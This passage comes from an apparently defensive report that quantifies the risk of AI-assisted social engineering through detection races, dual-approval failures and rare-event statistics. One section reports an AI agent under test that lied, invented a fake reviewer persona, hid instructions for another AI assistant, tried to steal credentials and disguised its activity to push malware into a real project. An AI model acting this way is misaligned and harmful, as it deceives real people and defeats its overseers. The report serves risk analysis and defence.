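| $0.10 | $500 | $194 |
| $0.03 | $150 | $190 |

When a conversation costs $20, an attacker has to choose targets carefully. At three cents, it is cheaper to talk to everyone than to work out whom to talk to. Attackers then target people they used to ignore as not worth the effort, and N rises sharply. Scammers may also tell more believable stories, because they have less reason to put off sceptical people when false leads cost almost nothing.

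Cheap AI also narrows the price difference between crude and tailored attacks. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated that an attacker with a language model pays $0.25 for an ordinary phishing email and $0.34 for a fully automated personalised one. At those prices, the personalised email is the better buy if it succeeds at least 36 per cent more often, and in the university experiment it got more than twice as many clicks. The prices are three years old, but the small gap between them matters more than their level. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, though that maximum applies to very large campaigns, and the attacker must first recover the cost of building the system.

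Herley's argument still applies to the expenses and risks that AI does not remove. A fraudster needs accounts to send messages from and a way to collect the money, and each extra message raises his risk of being caught. Although he loses only three cents when a target ignores a conversation, a report from one target may end the whole campaign.

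## Detection, stopping and second approvals

An attacker may be stopped before he makes every attempt he planned. If an employee reports a strange message and the company blocks the sender, later messages won't reach more gullible colleagues. The compounding formula leaves out this possibility because it counts every planned attempt. It matches the common saying among security specialists that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time.

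### The race between success and detection

Suppose each attempt can end in three ways. It succeeds with probability p, or the defenders catch it and shut down the whole campaign with probability d, or nothing happens and the attacker tries again. Let S be the probability that he succeeds before the defenders stop him. He succeeds at the first attempt with probability p. With probability 1 − p − d nothing happens, which puts him back where he started, with the same chance S. Therefore

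S = p + (1 − p − d) × S,

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + d).

If p is one in 10,000 and d is one in 100, S is about 1 per cent. The campaign lasts 99 attempts on average, so it makes no difference whether the attacker planned 50,000 attempts or five million. If the attacker plans N attempts, the chance is S × [1 − (1 − p − d)^N]. In this example, that is very close to S after 500 attempts.

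The next table shows the effect on the company that faces 50,000 attempts a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success.

| Chance that an attempt ends the campaign (d) | Chance of a compromise before that |
|---|---|
| Zero | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |

Even poor detection helps a great deal if it ends the campaign. A filter that silently blocks nine messages in ten would still let 5,000 through, leaving the company with a 39 per cent chance of a compromise. If staff noticed only one attempt in 1,000 but their report stopped the campaign, the chance would fall to 9 per cent.

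Detection also changes which uses of AI the head of security should worry about. Using AI to make ten times as many attempts adds almost nothing to the attacker's chance here, whereas using it to be ten times as persuasive raises his chance from 1 to 9 per cent. Using it to make people less suspicious also helps him, because it lowers d. The more personal emails in the study by Francia and colleagues seemed to have this effect.

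Only detections that end the campaign count towards d. Blocking one account achieves little if the attacker opens another. If he returned under a new name after nine out of ten detections, the effective d would fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and his chance of success would rise to 9 per cent.

### How often employees report phishing

The phishing experiment by Lain and colleagues provides real figures for both sides of the race. The company had added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. Employees reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated emails (9.4 per cent) and took a dangerous action, such as submitting a password, on 4,885 (4.1 per cent). If the emails had gone out one at a time and any report had ended the campaign, a dangerous action would have come first with probability

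4,885 / (4,885 + 11,035) = 31 per cent.

Without reporting, a campaign of even 100 such emails would succeed more than 98 per cent of the time.

The formula treats success and detection as separate outcomes, but some employees fell for an email and then reported it. Among untrained employees, 6 per cent of those who took a dangerous action reported the email immediately. This overlap has little effect on the result. Even if every dangerous action had also led to a report, the 31 per cent would rise only to 44 per cent. A victim's quick report can also limit the damage, since the company may be able to change a stolen password before anyone uses it.

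The averages hide large differences that an attacker could exploit. Employees who used computers frequently and for varied tasks reported 22 per cent of the simulated emails they received. Employees such as shop staff, who mostly used one specialised program, reported 7.6 per cent and were also the most likely to take a dangerous action. An attacker who contacted only this second group would therefore have a higher p and a lower d. The choice of story also mattered, with 17 per cent of recipients reporting the most reported email and only 6 per cent the least reported one.

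A report also leads to action only if someone believes it. Employees reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the experiment, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. If the security team had to read all of these, a report of real phishing could wait for hours. An automated system handled most of them and left staff with about 1.5 decisions a day. In the last five months, the researchers used reports of real phishing to find 252 large campaigns, which averaged 114 emails each.

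Companies can raise d. Employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more, and reporting did not decline over the 15 months. If employees had reported twice as many of the simulated emails, the attacker's chance of winning the race would have fallen from 31 to 18 per cent.

### Messages already on their way

A report doesn't stop messages that the attacker has already sent. Suppose he sends 100,000 messages at once, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, and people read them before anyone intervenes. He can expect ten compromises, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99 per cent. Detection then affects only what he can do with the compromises.

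Most campaigns fall somewhere between this and one attempt at a time. Let m be the number of attempts that reach people after the defenders catch the campaign but before they manage to stop it. The attacker fails only if he loses the original race and all m of these attempts fail too, so his chance of success is

1 − (1 − S) × (1 − p)^m.

With p at one in 10,000 and d at one in 100, the results are as follows.

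| Attempts that get through before the campaign stops (m) | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.4% |
| 10,000 | 63.6% |
| 100,000 | >99.9% |

The number of attempts matters again once the attacker can work faster than the defenders respond. A one-hour delay in responding is harmless if a human fraudster can hold three conversations in that time, but not if an AI can hold 10,000. However, an attacker who sends everything at once cannot use early failures to improve later messages.

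Lain and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of reports came within five minutes of an email's delivery, 20 per cent within 15 minutes and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. They estimate that a campaign against 100 employees would produce between eight and 25 reports, and that at least one would very probably arrive within five minutes. However, if each report independently has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance that at least one does is 93 per cent with 25 reports but only 57 per cent with eight. The speed of detection in a mass campaign is also an estimate, because the company spread its simulated emails over many months.

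Removing an email from every inbox after five minutes may be too late. Suppose 100 employees receive the email at the same moment, and employees fall for emails at the same pace as they report them. The chance that somebody has already taken a dangerous action is 34 per cent after five minutes and about 77 per cent after half an hour.

### When two people have to approve

A company can also require two people to approve anything dangerous. Suppose a payment needs approval from a clerk and a manager, and a fraudulent request fools each of them 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both approve the request one time in 10,000 (1% × 1%).

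The clerk's and the manager's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both are judging the same request. A forged email from the chief executive may look equally convincing to both, or the manager may approve the payment because the clerk already has. These are common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail together for the same reason.

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this, which they use for equipment such as backup pumps. Let β (beta) be the share of each person's mistakes that come from a cause that fools both of them. A shared cause then fools the pair with probability βp. Each person also makes separate mistakes with probability (1 − β)p, and if those are independent, they coincide with probability ((1 − β)p)². The chance that both people approve the request is approximately the sum:

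βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 1% and β at 10%, this gives 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. That is nearly 11 times the rate under independence, and shared causes account for more than nine tenths of it.

| Share of mistakes with a shared cause (β) | Chance that both approve a fraudulent request |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% |
| 1% | 0.020% |
| 10% | 0.108% |
| 50% | 0.503% |
| 100% | 1.000% |

The difference grows over many requests. If an attacker makes 1,000 independent requests, the chance that at least one gets past both people is 9.5 per cent when β is zero and 66 per cent when β is 10 per cent.

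A β of 10 per cent is only an illustration, but the hospital phishing trial shows how a shared story creates this kind of dependence. The trial's password and vacation messages had click rates of about 2 and 31 per cent. Suppose an attacker used them equally often, each time sending the same message to two random employees. Both employees would click about 4.8 per cent of the time, whereas squaring the average click rate gives 2.7 per cent. The gap arises even if the two employees never speak to each other, because a good story makes both more likely to click.

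Adding approvers does little to reduce the risk from shared causes. With β at 10 per cent, a third approver subject to the same causes would reduce the chance of a fraudulent payment only from 0.108 to 0.100 per cent. Halving β instead would reduce it to 0.059 per cent. The company would therefore gain more by having the manager check the request differently, for instance by phoning the chief executive on a number from the company directory, and by not showing her the clerk's decision first.

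The head of security could test this with simulated requests by measuring how often the manager approves a request that has already fooled the clerk. In the example, the manager approves 10.8 per cent of those requests, but only 1 per cent of fraudulent requests overall. Testing each person separately would not reveal this difference.

A manager who reports what she refuses can also end the campaign. Suppose the clerk refuses most fraudulent requests without telling anyone, but the manager reports every one she recognises, and a single report stops the attacker. The first request that fools the clerk then reaches the manager and decides the outcome. The attacker's chance of success is the chance that this request fools her too, which is 10.8 per cent however many requests he planned. It would be 1 per cent if the clerk's and manager's mistakes were independent.

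### A fake reviewer on GitHub

The AI agent that pressured a software maintainer in July 2026, mentioned in the first section, attacked an approval process by inventing a reviewer. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and was taking a cybersecurity test that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given it internet access and switched off Anthropic's misuse filters to measure what it could do.

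According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by infecting myNetwork, a real program on the code-sharing site GitHub. It submitted a change with hidden code to install malware. The change needed approval from the program's maintainer.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a syndicated Reuters report, the agent insisted that the change was harmless. It then opened another account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to back up its own claim and press the maintainer to accept the change. Demir said the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated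 environment and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about it, and both checks supported his suspicion. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

A maintainer who counted opinions would have seen two people in favour and one against, but the same agent was behind both supporters. Demir's check was more independent because he ran the code instead of relying on what anyone said about it. But he was not part of any formal approval process, and had come across the project while looking for work to add to his CV. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that the incident led security specialists to warn against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement.

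The refusal blocked the malicious code but did not end the campaign. AISI found that the agent had edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also emailed malicious downloads to the maintainer and another developer to try to steal a login that would let it approve the change itself, and it hid instructions intended for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the maintainer refused a second time and that the agent's session ended because it ran out of time.

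The attack was slow enough for people to respond. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours on it. AISI's security team took three days from the start of the unauthorised activity to notice suspicious traffic, on 28 July, but then stopped all the test runs within an hour. General security monitoring had picked up the agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time, and has since said it will introduce one.

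An agent might also stop by itself, but Mythos 5 rarely did. Anthropic replayed the incident from points in the agent's record. Adding a warning about harm to real people before the attack began cut the share of replays in which the model attacked from 83 to 13 per cent, according to Infobae. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when Anthropic inserted clear evidence that the developers were real.

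The maintainer's refusal is weak evidence about p, because a single failure would be unsurprising even if the attack worked half the time. The maintainer might also have accepted the change if Demir had not warned him. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It also cautioned that the test conditions had contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits.

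The other published figures from the incident are not success rates either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions across all the models it tested, but most were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 independent attempts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time in the replays.

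## Estimating rates too small to see in a test

The head of security needs an average success rate below about one in five million (δ/N) to keep the chance of any compromise below 1 per cent over 50,000 attempts. No experiment described so far could measure a rate that low. She could commission a far larger test, extrapolate from a smaller one, or count how often AI already influences people in everyday use.

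### What a test with no successes rules out

Suppose testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds. This doesn't prove that p is zero, but a high p would make such a clean result unlikely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would give a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest p that remains is the *95 per cent upper confidence bound*, which satisfies

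(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If none of n attempts in a test succeeds, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The bound is about 3 per cent after 100 failed attempts and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. The probability that p lies below the bound also depends on how plausible different values of p were before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

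The manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants, none of whom was asked to do anything damaging. Suppose a study of the same size had asked each person once to do something damaging, and everybody had refused. The upper bound on the success rate would be 3/10,101, or about 300 per million conversations. At that rate the company would suffer about 15 compromises a year, so even a study this large could not reassure the head of security.

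A test with no successes is weak evidence if it is only as large as the campaign. It is consistent with any p up to the value at which all N attempts would fail 5 per cent of the time, and at that value the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in the campaign. To bring the upper bound on this chance below δ, the test has to be larger than the campaign by a factor of ln(0.05) / ln(1 − δ), which is roughly 3/δ when δ is small.

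| Acceptable chance of any compromise (δ) | Clean attempts needed for each attempt in the campaign | For 50,000 attempts | For 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 216,000 | 4.3 million |
| 10% | 28 | 1.4 million | 28 million |
| 1% | 298 | 15 million | 298 million |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 150 million | 3 billion |

Showing that the chance of any success in a million attempts is below 1 per cent would therefore take about 300 million trials without a success. The company needs only 15 million, but if each were a ten-minute conversation, the participants would spend 2.5 million hours talking, or nearly 1,400 years of full-time work.

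These figures assume that the test produces no successes. With one success the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two to 6.3/n, so a single success means the testers need nearly 60 per cent more attempts to support the same claim. If they fix whatever went wrong, they can't simply carry on counting from where they were, because the earlier attempts tested the staff, AI or procedures as they were before the fix and are no longer direct evidence about the current ones.

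The attempts must also be independent. Repeated attempts on the same people count for less than attempts on new people, both in a test and in a campaign. If some people always give way and the rest never do, 10,000 conversations with different people in which nobody gives way would limit the share who always do to about three in 10,000. Ten such conversations with each of 1,000 people would limit it only to about three in 1,000. Similarly, a test that uses one story 10,000 times provides little information about the next story an attacker might invent.

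### Aircraft software and the million-year test

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with the software that flies aircraft and shuts down nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991; journal version 1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered systems whose chance of failure had to be between one in ten million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. They used the same compounding formula as this report, but applied it to inputs to a program instead of attempts to persuade a person.

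A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate well. If they waited for three failures, so that they could tell the system from one ten times worse, they would need 342 years with 10,000 copies.

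Butler and Finelli also looked at two shortcuts, one of which is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. Over six versions, one real program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent. If that trend continued, removing about 17 bugs would make the program reliable enough. But the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 42 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal operation.

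The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If shared mistakes make them fail together once in ten million hours, joint failures are a thousand times more frequent than the calculation suggests, yet 100 years of testing would most likely reveal none. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

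Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a wider range of evidence. They found that testing, models of improving reliability, backup systems and good engineering practice could each support only limited claims. Combining them allowed stronger claims, but for some real systems these would still fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. Society could then use such a system with limited confidence, decide not to use it, or set a less demanding requirement and openly defend that as a judgement about acceptable risk.

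Faster computers have since let engineers simulate very large numbers of tests, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper. But confidence in the results is then limited by other doubts, such as whether the simulation is realistic enough and whether the program that marks the results makes mistakes. They also say that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available about it, and they reject a common reading of their work, that it can never be below one in 10,000 or 100,000.

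Persuasion testers face a similar choice. They can run a small but realistic test on people, or a test on simulated people that can be as large as they like but may be unrealistic.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model that refuses a dangerous request might always refuse it, or might comply once in every 10,000 replies. An ordinary test scores both cases the same. Jones and colleagues, whose work appeared in the first section, use the difference to forecast failures that did not occur in the test. Their method has four steps.

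1. Take a set of test queries, for example 1,000, and estimate the *elicitation probability* of each, which is the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to ask the same query many times. When the behaviour is one exact sentence, the researchers can calculate its probability directly from the model.

2. Turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.

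3. For each of the ten highest scores, work out the share of queries that score at least as high. The highest of 1,000 scores has a share of one in 1,000, and the tenth highest has a share of one in 100. Then fit the straight line ln(share) = aψ + b through the ten points. The researchers expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample.

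4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). The result is a forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

In the following example the measured values are invented and the forecasts follow from the method.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | How the researchers know it |
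|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the testers asked each of the 1,000 queries once, they would almost certainly see no bad replies. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that gets a bad reply about once in every 60 tries. The testers can also combine the forecasts for all the queries into a chance of at least one bad reply, using the compounding formula with a different p for each query.

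Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For the riskiest query, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

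Some large misses raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, though most forecasts were much closer. Even a tenfold error is serious for a security decision. If the head of security received a forecast of a 1 per cent risk of compromise and it was ten times too low, the true risk would be nearly 10 per cent.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. The researchers did not test it against attackers who change their queries when earlier ones fail. They also checked forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and a line that fits well over that range could fit poorly beyond it. Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation applies here too, although the new method at least produces forecasts that later data can contradict. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the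 forecasts during deployment, when developers can see whether the highest scores are growing as expected.

#### Work since 2025

The method needs many replies to measure small elicitation probabilities. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 replies to a query, a sample of 500 will usually contain no bad ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) could estimate rates of about that size from 500 replies with *importance sampling*. They sample replies from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then give each bad reply less weight to compensate. A bad reply that the altered model gives once in 10 times and the original gives once in 10,000 counts as one thousandth of a bad reply.

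Angell and colleagues also found that testing each request once can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They therefore warn against relying on the rate for one wording, and use extreme value theory to forecast the risk of untested queries.

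*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers precise estimates for single rare events, which could serve as inputs to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for testers who can see only a model's replies, which also searches for the kinds of prompt that cause the worst behaviour. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training AI agents so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst performance in deployment. All these methods estimate what an AI system will do, not how a person will respond.

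### Why the forecasts do not carry over to people

Researchers can measure an elicitation probability because a model starts every new conversation in the same state. An employee who has refused to give a stranger her password will remember the request and may be suspicious of the next one. Testers would need to repeat the same first meeting tens of thousands of times to detect a one in 10,000 chance that she hands it over, but they can hold that meeting only once. The result is also just a yes or a no, so they can't score how close she came.

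Phishing exercises come closest to measuring an individual's rate, because they test the same person several times. But the experiment by Lain and colleagues sent each employee only eight emails, so the lowest rate above zero it could record for an employee was one in eight. An employee who clicks on one email in 100 would click on none of the eight about 92 per cent of the time, and one who clicks on one in 10,000 would almost always click on none. Their records would usually be identical, although the first employee is 100 times as likely to click.

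The method might work better for messages than for people. Testers can send the same message to thousands of employees who have never seen it to measure its success rate. If they did this for 1,000 messages, they could use the success rates of the top ten to forecast how well the best of 100,000 would do. This would help estimate the risk from an attacker who tries many messages, provided that they come from the same distribution as the tested ones. But testers would need a huge number of attempts to measure rare successes, and a test of real compromises would have to persuade some people to do something harmful, so testers would probably have to count clicks instead.

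#### What simulated people can replace

Simulated employees avoid these problems, since testers can reset them, copy them and talk to them millions of times. They can help testers learn about the persuader, such as whether an AI will attempt a scam at all, which tactics it tries and whether a filter catches them. They can also reveal weaknesses before anyone runs a smaller test on real people.

Simulated employees can be used to estimate p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, only if they comply as often as real employees do. Suppose real employees would comply with one attempt in 10,000, but simulated employees comply with only one in 100,000. After ten million simulated conversations, the testers would have about 100 successes and a precise estimate that was ten times too low. Running more conversations would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. In the experiments by Akbulut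 and colleagues, the AI also behaved differently with simulated participants, so its side of the conversation may add to the error.

Testers could compare how often simulated and real people do something common, such as clicking on a tempting email. Matching rates would be some reason to trust the simulation, but they would not show that the rates also match for an act that one person in 10,000 would commit. In the same way, a model of software reliability can be accurate for unreliable programs and wrong for very reliable ones.

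OpenAI researchers have simulated deployment using real users' messages. They take past ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have a new model write one instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often new models would misbehave, then compared the predictions with the rates observed after release. Half the predictions were within a factor of about 1.5 of the observed rates.

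The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software environments, not to changes in what users asked. Even when a simulation uses real human messages, an unrealistic detail elsewhere can cause a large error.

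The method also can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues propose including more risky conversations and correcting for their overrepresentation afterwards, but that would not help if a new model could fail in ways that no old conversation would trigger.

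A more basic limitation for persuasion is that the simulation ends when the new model has replied, so the person never answers. It could measure how often a model pressures users, but not how often they give way. Simulating the person's answer would bring back the problem of checking whether it was realistic.

OpenAI's researchers used real records to check one kind of simulation, in which a model imitated the software tools that coding agents use. After improvements, another model that had to tell real records from simulated ones mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. A company that wanted to check simulated employees this way would need records of attacks on real employees, including enough successful ones to compare.

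### Counting influence in real use

AI companies can look for harmful influence in past conversations. These involve real people with real problems, and they far outnumber the conversations researchers could afford to run in an experiment.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to classify the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. One category was "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. This potential counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them.

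The models classified 0.076 per cent of conversations in the sample as having severe reality distortion potential. That is about one in 1,300, or around 1,140 conversations. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would give about 76,000 daily. The 100 million figure is illustrative, not a count of Claude's conversations.

Besides measuring the potential for harm, the researchers looked for signs that a distorted belief had taken hold, such as a user acting on it. They call this "actualised" distortion and found it in 0.048 per cent of conversations (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.045 to 0.052 per cent). In a further 0.018 per cent they found actualised *action* distortion, for instance when someone sent a message that Claude had written and then regretted it. The researchers looked for actualised harm in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048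 by 0.076 would not give the share of severe cases that led to harm.

The true rates of actualised harm are probably higher, because a user who acts on bad advice and never mentions doing so leaves no trace in the conversation. Complaints would be an even worse guide, since people who have come to believe something false usually don't know it. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with actualised reality distortion more often than to conversations in general.

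In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* described conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare. According to *ChatGPT*, a City AM article about the announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. This amounts to about 560,000 people. The article gives 0.15 per cent for suicidal thoughts or emotional over-reliance.

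The OpenAI figures describe the state of the users, many of whom may have been ill before they opened ChatGPT, so they do not measure the chatbot's influence. They are also rates per user per week, while Anthropic's are per conversation, and the two can differ a great deal. Suppose each user has 20 conversations a week and 0.076 per cent of all conversations are severe. If these are spread at random, about 1.5 per cent of users will have at least one. If they are concentrated among a few users, the share could be as low as 0.076 per cent.

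Rates from safety tests cannot replace these counts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that its mental-health tests use deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates do not represent average use. Multiplying such a rate by the number of daily conversations would greatly overstate the number of errors per day.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Nobody can read 1.5 million conversations, so companies rely on an automated classifier to flag the worrying ones. When these are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real cases.

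Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier catches 90 per cent of these. In a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 90 of them. The table shows how the result changes with the share of the other 999,900 that it wrongly flags.

| Ordinary conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Apparent rate per 10,000 conversations |
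|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 10.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |

Even a classifier that correctly labels 99.9 per cent of ordinary conversations makes the problem look 11 times as common as it is here. The last row gives the correct rate only because the ten false alarms offset the ten harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

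If a company knows how often its classifier errs, it can correct the count. Let c be the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches and f the share of ordinary ones that it wrongly flags. Then

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (c − f).

The correction works badly when f is uncertain. In the second row of the table, the classifier flags 10.9 conversations in 10,000. That implies a true rate of one in 10,000 if f is ten in 10,000, but 6.6 in 10,000 if f is five in 10,000.

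The rule of three also applies to measuring f precisely. To show that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary conversations, testers would need to run it on about 300,000 ordinary conversations without a false alarm, and somebody would have to confirm that those conversations really were ordinary.

It is often easier to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If 8 per cent of the sample are harmful, the company can estimate that about 8 per cent of all flags are correct. This corrects for false alarms but not for the harmful conversations that the classifier missed, which are scattered among hundreds of thousands that it did not flag. Privacy also limits how many conversations anyone may read.

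These errors could matter for Anthropic's figures. If its classifier had wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases would have been false alarms. There is no evidence that it did, and the design makes it less likely, because one model screened each conversation before a stronger model rated it. But both were Claude models reading the same text, so they might have misjudged the same passages.

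Sharma and colleagues compared the models with human reviewers. The first screening kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations. More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This is good agreement for a broad survey, but it counts a moderate case rated as severe as a match, and it does not measure how often the model rates an ordinary conversation as severe. The narrow confidence interval around 0.048 per cent covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the classifier. The researchers say their results are not high-precision estimates.

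Counts can be more reliable for following changes over time. If the same classifier makes the same share of false alarms each month, a rise in flags means a rise in real cases. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They could not tell whether the model, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. A change in the mix of conversations could also change the share of false alarms.

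### Why accidental influence does not give the rate for an attack

Even a perfect count of these conversations would not give the head of security her p, because Claude was not trying to make anybody believe in a conspiracy. In the most common pattern, users looked for confirmation of an idea they already had and built on each answer. An attacker, by contrast, has to persuade the target to accept a goal that the target does not initially share.

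The success rate of a deliberate attack could be higher or lower than the 0.048 per cent figure for accidental influence. An attacker can choose his targets and improve his story, which would raise the rate. But Claude's users came to it willingly and often trusted it, while a stranger who writes to an employee has to earn that trust first, which would lower the rate.

The count would also miss most attacks. Sharma and colleagues removed conversations in which the user had malicious intentions, because they were studying harm to users. If a fraudster asked Claude to write a message to a victim, the study would exclude that conversation, and the victim's reply would arrive in an email account that Anthropic cannot see. If the fraudster ran a model on his own computer, no AI company would have a record of the attack.

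The study is more useful for showing where influence is strong. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. About one user conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, and actualised harm was more common when users were vulnerable or treated the AI as an authority. An average over all conversations, most of which are about harmless subjects, hides these differences. The differences suggest that an attacker who could read these conversations might find susceptible people, but they do not show how many of those people would give him a password.

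The company's own records are closer to what the head of security needs because they concern real attacks on her staff. Unlike a classifier's count, though, they don't reliably show how many attempts there were. Suppose she has records of 5,000 reported attempts and five compromises, which looks like a success rate of one in 1,000. If employees reported only about one attempt in ten, as in the phishing experiment by Lain and colleagues, there were about 50,000 attempts and the rate is about one in 10,000. The rate is higher than that if the company has missed some compromises, such as stolen passwords that attackers have not yet used.

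## What a security argument must claim and show

The head of security can use an estimate of p, or an upper limit on it, to argue that her company is safe enough. She first has to state exactly what she is claiming, or she may end up with good evidence for a different claim.

### The parts of a complete claim

She might write:

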